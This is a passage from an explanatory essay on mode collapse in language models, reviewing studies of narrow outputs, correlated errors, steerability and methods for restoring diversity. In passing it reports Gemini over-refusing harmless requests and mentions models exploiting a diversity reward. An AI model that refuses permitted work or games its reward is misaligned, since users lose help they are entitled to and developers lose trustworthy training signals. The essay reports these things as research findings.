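Adding noise after training doesn't have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In another navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine added random noise to the standard policy's actions. The noisy policy got past a new obstacle, but only by straying into areas that carried a heavy penalty. The maximum-entropy policy had learned to act precisely near those areas and vary its actions elsewhere.

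These experiments support the claim that variety helps after a shift, as long as the alternatives are good solutions and at least one of them still works after the change. The machines also received a clear score after every trial, which many users of language models never provide.

### Tests on language models

A direct test on language models would compare how quickly two versions of one model recover after the task changes, where both start out equally accurate but one is much narrower. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though several experiments come close to part of it.

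Some studies examine how a model adapts within a single conversation, while its weights stay fixed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets 100 times in search of gold coins. Each prompt listed the results of earlier visits. When both planets yielded coins 25% of the time, people in an earlier experiment divided their visits about equally on average. At the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs.

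When one planet gave a reward on 75% of visits and the other on 25%, the models at that setting chose the better planet 95% to 98% of the time. They switched planets after 1% to 10% of unrewarded visits.

This rigidity barely reduced the models' rewards in the experiment. When payoffs are equal, every choice is equally good, and when they are unequal, it is best to stay with the better planet. Rigidity would reduce rewards more if the payoffs swapped. A model that switched after 2% of its failures would need an average of 67 visits to leave the planet that had become worse, compared with 13 for a model that switched after 10%. A long run of failures might make a model switch sooner, but Wang and colleagues never changed the payoffs, which they suggest doing in future work.

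*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task where the better option changed. For 50 trials, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the two rates were swapped. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had been better, and in some runs it didn't adjust, although its training data had included a similar task. This is evidence of poor adaptation, but it doesn't show that collapse was responsible, because there was no more varied version of Centaur for comparison.

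Another experiment used a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) divides mistakes into those that follow the old rule and all others. People made more of the other mistakes, while every model tested except DeepSeek made more old-rule mistakes. Even a perfect player must apply the old rule once to discover that it no longer works. A high share of old-rule mistakes therefore doesn't by itself show rigidity, because a model that adapts at once will also have a high share if it makes hardly any other mistakes.

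The closest evidence on retraining comes from *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, saving one copy after 2 passes through the data and another after 32. The second copy was far narrower (average entropy per token of 0.024, compared with 0.184). It was also slightly more accurate on a standard mathematics test (15.8%, compared with 15.2%), so an ordinary evaluation would have ranked it higher. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning.

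| Average score on eight tests | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy after 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| Copy after 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

The narrower copy started ahead but finished behind, as the recovery calculation predicts. However, the experiment can't separate low entropy from the other effects of 16 times as much fine-tuning, which also moved some of the model's weights very far from their original values. During reinforcement learning, the narrower copy had larger gradients, yet its weights changed less. Both stages of training used mathematics, so the experiment is more about further improvement on a familiar task than recovery from a shift, although three of the eight tests covered other subjects.

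Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model that handles customer service requests. After reinforcement learning, the heavily tuned version succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the other version. The paper says the heavily tuned version also did worse on airline tasks, but its reported score there is higher, at 19.9% compared with 16.1%. So even within this one paper, a narrow start was not consistently a disadvantage.

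Two other papers from 2026 compare fine-tuning methods by how well models perform after later reinforcement learning. *SED-SFT* (2026) uses a method that encourages diversity at selected points in the text. One model trained this way scored 42.3 before reinforcement learning and 57.2 after it, compared with 43.3 and 56.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. The more varied version started one point behind and finished 1.2 points ahead, a small difference for a single model. *PriFT* (2026) reports larger gains in average accuracy after reinforcement learning, of 3.7 and 5.0 points on two models, and links them to the greater variety that its method preserves. Its models were also strong before reinforcement learning, so variety may explain only part of their lead.

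A model's score before further training is a poor guide to how much it can still learn. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high scores after supervised fine-tuning did not reliably predict later gains, and that training can raise those scores by repeating a smaller set of examples. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, and that on most benchmarks entropy is not a reliable substitute for measuring performance. A developer would learn more about how well a model would cope with a particular change by simulating that change than by measuring how varied the model's outputs are.

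## What collapse costs when the model's beliefs are wrong

Collapse can also do harm in a world that stays the same, if the model specialised on a mistaken belief or value. A model's beliefs here are the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, which can differ from how often it produces those answers. Some models produce a single answer but still give substantial probability to others. It takes much more evidence to correct models that have come to give the alternatives almost no probability.

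### One answer from an unsure model

If a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being right, it scores best on a single attempt by answering A every time. This is honest if it adds "probably". Without that word, the user can't distinguish the reply from one given with 99% confidence, and may make a worse decision. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs £1,000 and a £100 test would settle the question. At 70%, acting without the test has an expected cost of £300, so the test is worth buying. At 99%, the expected cost is only £10, so the test isn't worth buying.

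Asking a collapsed model the same question again will not reveal its uncertainty. If asked ten times, it gives the same answer every time, whereas a model that drew its answers in proportion to its beliefs would give ten identical answers only about 3% of the time. A user could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measures this gap in GPT-4o. When told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When the shares were reversed, it settled on B. Its answers showed which option had the larger share but not how much larger. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five tasks of this kind, the total variation distance from the target (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) averaged 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing.

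The prompts stated the target, so to describe it the model had to do little more than repeat it. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is better evidence that the knowledge survives, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. The distance from the real results was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 simulated Americans, but 0.22 when it estimated the distribution in a single reply. An error of 0.22 is still large, so the model's beliefs about public opinion were partly wrong as well as poorly reflected in its simulated answers.

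*Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that after a small model was trained further to draw from a given distribution, the distance between its stated and sampled distributions was 0.03 and 0.04 on two tasks, compared with 0.25 at the best temperature setting. If a little training can close the gap, the fault probably lies in how the model turns its beliefs into outputs, not in the beliefs.

Models could instead express their uncertainty in words. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. But a collapsed model repeats an answer it is 70% sure of as reliably as one it is 99% sure of. A developer who measured uncertainty by repeating questions would wrongly conclude that the model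 was confident about everything, and would need another measure, such as the model's internal signals. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models appear to have such signals but often fail to convey them.

Reporting doubt accurately also has limits. A model that is right 75% of the time could attach "75% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users would not know which answers to check. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with more informative confidence scores, typical of those in published studies. If it withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it would also withhold 52% of its correct ones.

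Kalavasis and colleagues proved that reducing false statements below a critical rate forces a model to give up much of its output diversity. Training against factual errors could therefore cause some mode collapse. Hedging also does not help with errors the model makes with full confidence.

### How a small prior resists evidence

A prior is the set of probabilities held before new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. If each independent observation is five times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, then after n observations

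odds for the claim = prior odds × 5ⁿ

Suppose the claim is in fact true, but the model starts out thinking it unlikely.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Probability after two observations | Observations needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1:9 | 74% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 1:999,999 | 0.0025% | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Making the prior a hundred times smaller adds only about three observations, so a small prior slows recovery only modestly when good evidence is plentiful. It matters more in a short conversation, where a user may offer only one or two facts. Learning by trial and error is far more sensitive to the starting probability, because recovery time is roughly proportional to one over that probability.

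A language model can't reach the last row of the table, because softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, but tuning can bring it close. A weak KL penalty can leave one answer e^100 times as likely as another, and reversing those odds would take 63 observations that each favor the less likely answer by 5 to 1. This comparison holds only if the tuned odds are also the model's beliefs, and the results for GPT-4o show that they may not be.

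The observations must also be independent. Five articles that repeat one press release count as one observation, which would raise a prior of 0.1% to only 0.5%. A reader who counted them as five would wrongly reach 76%. The same mistake is easy to make when the five sources are language models.

### Five advisers or five copies

Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 84% of the time:

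10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

A user who asks a collapsed model the same question five times gets the same answer five times. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, repeating it doesn't raise the chance.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If the errors of n advisers have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

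effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where a model tends to make the same mistakes whatever the random seed. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different strategy did not fix this.

The formula describes how much the vote varies, but not whether a larger group would eventually be right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this depends on how often a shared influence makes each adviser more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose advisers are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on trick questions, which make up a fifth of the total. Each adviser is again right 70% of the time overall. Five of them reach 79% by majority, and very large groups settle at 80%, because they get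 nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong. If the shared influence had made some questions harder without pushing anyone below 50%, a large enough group would still get nearly everything right.

Models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

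Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent advisers too. Mistakes in the answer key could also make two accurate models look wrong in the same way. Neither possibility helps a user who hopes a second model will catch the first one's mistake on a tempting question.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent models with the same individual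 error patterns reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

An error in that study is a departure from the human majority. People often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. People's errors were also correlated, but less than the models' errors were. On the three datasets Kohli tested, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, and the panels of models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5.

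Two other measurements look similar but are weaker. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models' answers carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. But it calculates the correlation from all the answers, both right and wrong, so five perfect models would count as one because they would always agree.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome raises the correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters' guesses varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

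Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this on the forecasting site Metaculus by comparing the community's predictions on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The predictions moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than movement toward the truth would explain. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an influence. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had less reason than most people to copy them.

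In hiring, models could make the decisions directly. Kim and colleagues simulated companies hiring for the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every company ranked at random. Some of those applicants may have been unqualified, and careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too. But if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying to more companies will help less than the applicant expects.

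More varied outputs would not correct a mistaken belief. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the true answer and 70% to a false one. If the model is collapsed, it gives the false answer every time. If it instead draws five answers in proportion to those probabilities, the majority answer is right only 16% of the time. But the true answer appears at least once 83% of the time, which helps a user who can check the answers.

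### When the objective leaves out variety

A value missing from a model's objective is harder to notice than a false belief about a fact, because evidence can contradict only the false belief. For example, if an image model's objective rewards realism and fit to the prompt but not variety, the model could answer a hundred requests for a judge with a hundred convincing men and still get the highest score. More training on the same objective would not change that.

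Bloomberg journalists found something close to this in 2023, when they tested the image model Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in only about 3% of its pictures of judges, although about 34% of US judges were women. Counting only men and women, the collision ratio is 1.71. A person who wants one picture of a judge may be satisfied with any of them. The harm comes from thousands of such pictures in lessons, advertisements and presentations, which together give the impression that judges are men.

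Stereotyped pictures aren't always a sign of mode collapse. If 97% of the judges in the training photographs were men, a model that drew 97% men would match its training data and still misrepresent the profession. Choosing what share of the pictured judges should be women is partly a question of values, so it can't be settled from the training data. A developer might aim for the share of women among judges today, their share of the population, or a higher share meant to encourage girls to study law.

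Google's attempt to broaden such defaults failed publicly in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people, and American founding fathers as people who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

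The historical pictures were over-dispersed. A request for a German soldier in 1943 leaves much less of the person's appearance open than a request for "a judge" does. If the right target has a single group and a model divides its pictures equally among four groups, the collision ratio is 0.25. Google had corrected a missing value with a rule that was too general, and tests on prompts such as "a doctor" would not have revealed the problem.

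Developers of text models have written related aims into the documents that set out how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to help people reason well and to avoid encouraging dependence on AI or a homogenisation of views. The company's reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all toward its own opinions could have an outsized effect. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, emphasise well-supported ones, and not steer users by leaving viewpoints out.

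These aims are easier to check in one conversation than across millions. A model could present the same three views of a disputed question to everyone who asked, and treat all three fairly. No single conversation would look biased, but a fourth view would be missing from all of them. The aims also have no effect unless the model can act on them, and some kinds of tuning may weaken that ability.

### Whether a prompt can move a tuned model

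A narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it. For instance, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat should stop when it learns that the user is vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore separates default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from in-context steerability, the model's ability to adopt another perspective when told to. The paper tests whether training that produces default collapse also damages steerability.

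They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For example, one question about attitudes to uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The team trained twelve copies of each model, one to favour each end of each dimension. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

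The team trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, and Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning using a learned reward. A test question counted as steerable only if the model picked the matching answer both when told to favour one end and when told to favour the other, so a model that ignored its instructions would score zero.

The table gives Llama-3.1's averages over the twelve copies. The last column shows the effect of a later repair, in which the team trained the copies only to recognise which answer expresses a given view.

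| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained end by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both matching answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in written answers, from 1 to 7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

On multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned copies picked the trained answer almost regardless of the prompt. Their compliance fell much less when they wrote their own answers. When told to argue for the side opposite their training, they scored 5.1, down from 6.3, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. Most people ask chatbots for written answers, so the multiple-choice drop from 88% to 0.9% greatly overstates what a typical user would notice.

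A strong default did not always reduce steerability. In GPT-4.1 mini, DPO produced a nearly complete default at every strength the team tried, but steerability stayed above 80% when training kept the model close to its starting point and fell below 25% when training let it move furthest away. Developers could apparently stop training early enough, or penalise distance from the starting point more heavily, to get a firm default that users can still override.

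The reinforcement learning runs show how a disputed value can become a near-universal default. With a KL penalty weight of 0.001, Llama-3.1 picked the trained end on 92% of test questions when every training label favoured that end. It did so on 93% when the team reversed a random quarter of the labels, and still on 70% when they reversed 45%. The theory of preference tuning predicts this amplification of majorities, although here the disagreement was between questions, not between people judging the same question.

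Dierking and colleagues asked whether the tuned models could no longer recognize which answer matched an instruction, or could recognize it but did not follow the instruction. Recognition and steerability mostly fell together, and training on recognition alone restored both. They note that this doesn't prove the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and training on one may improve performance on the other.

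Two of their other results count against a simple causal explanation. Before any training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on more questions than it recognised, so recognition as they measured it can't be strictly necessary for following them. When they repeated the fine-tuning with political survey questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

The team deliberately made the training one-sided and says the experiment is not meant to describe deployed models, which developers train on many objectives at once. It also ran each configuration only once. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can make a default hard to override, but it does not show how often that happens in commercial chatbots.

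Following an instruction about values is also different from accepting a correction about facts. Dierking and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. During instruction tuning, models first relied more on the information in the prompt, then less as tuning continued. A user who supplies the right fact may therefore have less success correcting a heavily tuned model, even if the model's beliefs allow for that fact.

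### Tracing a mistake back through past decisions

The reader who raised the problem of mistaken beliefs thought it was less serious for people than a change in the world. People who discover that a belief was wrong can look for the decisions they based on it and change them.

Revisiting past decisions works best for someone who has recorded the reasons for them. Suppose the grant-maker turned down animal charities because she believed they could not measure their results. If her notes give that reason, she can find those rejections and reopen them once she learns she was wrong. If they list only her decisions, she has to reconstruct the reasons from memory. The colleagues she trained on past awards may never have known the reasons, and some of the charities may have closed. She also has to discover the mistake first, which is unlikely if she never sees an animal charity's results.

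Language models have no such notes. Training spreads each example's effect over parameters that also serve many other answers, and it leaves no record of which answers depend on which belief. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next user gets the old default. If someone asks why it gave an answer, it generates a new explanation that may not describe how it produced the answer.

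The model's developers are better able to correct the mistake. If they have kept the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training, they can look for the examples that caused the mistake, go back to an earlier copy and train again. But they can't easily recall the essays, hiring decisions or pictures that people have already made with the model's help.

The steerability experiment suggests that mistaken lessons spread to topics left out of training, and that repairs can too. Llama-3.1's one-sided fine-tuning included no questions about work or family, yet the trained end became its default on 99% of questions on those topics. Recognition training, which also left them out, restored steerability on them to 93% or more but barely changed the default. To test directly whether models can trace the effects of a mistake, researchers could teach a model a false belief, record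 the answers that depend on it, correct the belief, and count how many of those answers change.

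## Ways to restore diversity and what each one costs

The easiest ways to restore variety change how a user samples from the model or what the prompt asks for, without changing the model's weights. The others retrain the model with a different objective or different examples. One person with ten attempts, a thousand people with one attempt each, and a developer facing a changed world need variety for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may not help the others.

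### Sampling

Raising the temperature has little effect when one answer has extreme odds, and it often adds more bad tokens than good ones. Suppose a model's favourite next token has a probability of 99%, ten other good tokens split 0.5% equally, and 10,000 bad tokens split the remaining 0.5% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers the favourite only to about 93%, while the good tokens rise to a total of about 1.7% and the bad ones to about 5.3%.

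| Temperature | Favourite | Ten other good tokens | 10,000 bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 4% | 37% |
| 2 | 12% | 3% | 85% |

No temperature gives the good alternatives more than 4%, because the bad tokens are so much more numerous.

A cutoff, which discards all but the highest-ranked tokens, solves this toy case. Keeping the top 11 removes every bad token, and a temperature of 2 then gives the good alternatives 18% of the probability. But this works only if good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They had the model complete a text from each candidate token at one point, then used a judge model to check whether the result was valid. In a story by a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, good tokens kept appearing far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones.

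The team then followed the branches for up to three tokens and calculated the best possible cutoff at each branch. Even that cutoff had to discard good tokens or keep bad ones, and the trade-off worsened with each step. Larger models did only slightly better. Small losses compound over a long text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only 0.5% of the valid texts remain reachable.

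This is a good reason not to expect any cutoff to recover all the lost variety. However, the team counts every valid text equally, and 0.5% of all possible stories may still be far more than anyone needs. A little extra randomness can help a user who can make many attempts and check them. Slocum and colleagues found that raising the temperature improved a model's results on hard mathematics problems over many attempts, although a temperature of 1.2 was too high in nearly all their tests. Extra randomness is less suitable when many users each get one attempt, because nobody filters out the bad answers.

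### Asking for several answers

A tuned model that keeps telling the same joke may still be able to produce many others. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of one joke. The model typically answers a request for one joke with a familiar one, but it has to give several to answer the longer request. In creative writing, the team reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, with no loss of safety or factual accuracy, and larger gains for more capable models.

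The request for probabilities may contribute little to this gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model can think of. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set. It then divides by the total for a set of the same size with no repeats and perfect scores. With 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended prompts, the results were:

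| Prompt | Llama, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to list all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized Sampling instructions | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| The same instructions, without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |

The plain request did best with both models, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write several answers in one reply, where each answer can depend on the earlier ones. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both models are old and Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in more capable ones. The version that Liu and colleagues tested also differs in asking for all possible responses instead of five.

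Asking a model to list many answers in one reply produces more distinct answers but lowers their quality. For each of a set of real chatbot requests, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers from a model picked at random from 18. When the model gave one answer per reply, an average of 13.7 answers were distinct, and mean quality was 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. When it listed as many as it could, the number of distinct answers rose to 27.8, but mean quality fell to 3.7. Quality also declined over the course of a list. On the 92 open-ended prompts, listed answers were only about a third as long as single ones.

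Whether it is worth trading quality for diversity depends on the user. The model with the highest coverage on the chatbot requests was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with a mean quality of 3.0, for a coverage of 23.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with a mean quality of 5.0, for a coverage of 20.8%. Someone who wants a few good ideas would probably prefer Claude's answers, despite their lower coverage.

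The same team trained a program to predict which of the 18 models would give the best set for each request. Using it raised coverage from 23.8% to 26.3%, whereas choosing the best model every time would have given 33.0%. It took two to three times as long as using the best single model. On the separate set of 92 prompts, the improvement was not statistically significant, though a variant of the program did slightly better.

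Prompting also restores only part of the lost diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model write stories and measured the entropy of features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Asking for several varied stories at once raised the tuned models' entropy, but not to the base models' level. With direct prompting, variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among tuned ones. The larger gains from Verbalized Sampling in capable models may partly reflect how much variety those models had lost.

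Asking a model for a list of answers helps a person who wants to compare alternatives or test them one by one. It helps less across many users than one would expect from the diversity scores. If everyone gets the same five coffee jokes and uses the first, they all tell the same joke. A service could fix this by picking one item from each list at random. Asking for probabilities can also reveal a collapsed model's uncertainty about a fact.

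### Equal rewards for every good answer

Reward tuning with a KL penalty makes an answer's ideal probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so small differences in reward or in the reference model can leave one answer dominant. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel both differences with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch of sampled answers, the method finds those whose reward reaches a threshold. Among these it picks the one that the reference model considers most probable, called the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every answer y above the threshold with

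r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward, and training continues as usual. Substituting the new reward into the ideal probability cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). This value is the same for every answer above the threshold, so they are all equally likely at the optimum.

Suppose a reference model outputs "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30%, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 that both pass the threshold. At β = 0.05, ordinary training would raise "dog" to 94.5%. MARA makes "dog" the anchor and raises the reward for "cat" to 1.0 + 0.05 × log(0.7/0.3), or about 1.04, which makes the optimum 50:50. The change in reward can be tiny. If one correct method is 15 times as common as another and β is 0.001, a bonus of 0.0027 for the rarer method makes them equally likely.

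With MARA, as with DiverseGRPO, an even split is over-dispersed if the correct mix was 70:30. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and MARA ignores differences in quality above it. If the reward model wrongly scores a strange answer highly, MARA makes that answer more likely, along with the good ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on outputting 1 or 2 at random, a task where ordinary training had collapsed in every run but one. Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and gave valid answers as reliably as ordinary training did. The team then used MARA to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chat requests, scoring its answers with a reward model. The table compares the result with RLOO, the ordinary reinforcement learning method they added MARA to. Higher is better in every column.

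| Model | Reward from a separate model | Variety of phrases | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of phrases, but restored none of the lost embedding diversity. The forward KL version gave more kinds of answer, while the reverse KL version's gain was within the margin of error. The results are probably mixed because MARA equalises the probability of exact texts instead of ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, making every wording equally likely makes the first idea a hundred times as likely as the second.

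The drug discovery experiments fit this explanation. With the same number of evaluations, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but about the same number of groups of structurally different molecules. More distinct outputs help a chemist who will test many of them, but they offer limited protection if a whole family of molecules turns out to be unsuitable.

### A separate weight for variety

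Soft Preference Learning, which weights the two parts of the KL penalty separately, keeps the raters' preferences but amplifies them less. Its objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is its cross-entropy with the reference model. The optimal π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α), and setting α equal to β gives the ordinary penalty. If raters are split 80:20 and the reference model is neutral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the majority answer's share from 99.9999% to 94%, and setting α to 1 reproduces the raters' 80:20 split.

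Raising α above β has the same effect as raising the temperature of whole answers instead of single tokens. The difference matters for long texts. If a higher token temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being an error, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Raising the temperature of whole answers preserves their order from most to least probable.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. When they added the usual cutoffs to DPO, Soft Preference Learning was still better in six. Very high values of α reduced quality, but the text rarely became nonsense. The best results came from values between the ordinary penalty and full proportional representation.

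Soft Preference Learning helps most when a user has many attempts at a hard problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On hard school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts, and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. Models tuned with it were also less overconfident on multiple-choice questions and about as accurate, which reduces the harm from mistaken beliefs. The main drawback is that a developer has to choose α during training, whereas a user can change the temperature at any time.

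### Matching a distribution and assigning roles

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes DMPO, a training method for problems whose answers a program can score. The model samples a group of answers, and training moves their relative probabilities toward being proportional to their rewards. On hard optimisation problems written as text, DMPO reached a quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%, and results in mathematics improved by 2.0%. These figures measure the quality of the solutions, so they are only indirect evidence of greater variety. Because DMPO depends on the sampled answers, it would not help restore an approach that the model no longer produces.

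*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each request six times, and each time the system prompt assigns it a different role, numbered 1 to 6, without describing the role. An answer earns a diversity reward equal to its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. Without this condition, a model could earn the reward by writing irrelevant text. Penalties for excessive length, switching language and formatting errors discourage other ways of exploiting the reward.

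MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests from 0.132 to 0.482 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers without written reasoning. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability, taken without a role prompt, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. In 100 replies to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before training. The numbered roles alone did not explain the increase in diversity, since the trained model's embedding diversity was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same role prompts.

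The gains were uneven. On the task of proposing a future scientific paper from earlier work, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly. In the version that reasons before answering, the distance on open-ended requests reached 0.909, or a similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues gave a rough similarity range of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Some of these answers may therefore have had little to do with the question, although similarities from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. On another creative benchmark, the same version's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

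MoDA is more practical than a permanent increase in randomness because users can choose when to apply it. They can leave the roles out when they want a fact and run all six when they want ideas. A service with many users who each make one request could assign the roles at random.

### Training on human answers

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the spread of its examples, so varied human answers should restore human variety. Skobelev and colleagues examined when this works. They imagine training many copies of a model, each on a different sample from the target distribution. The average collision ratio is then

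E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

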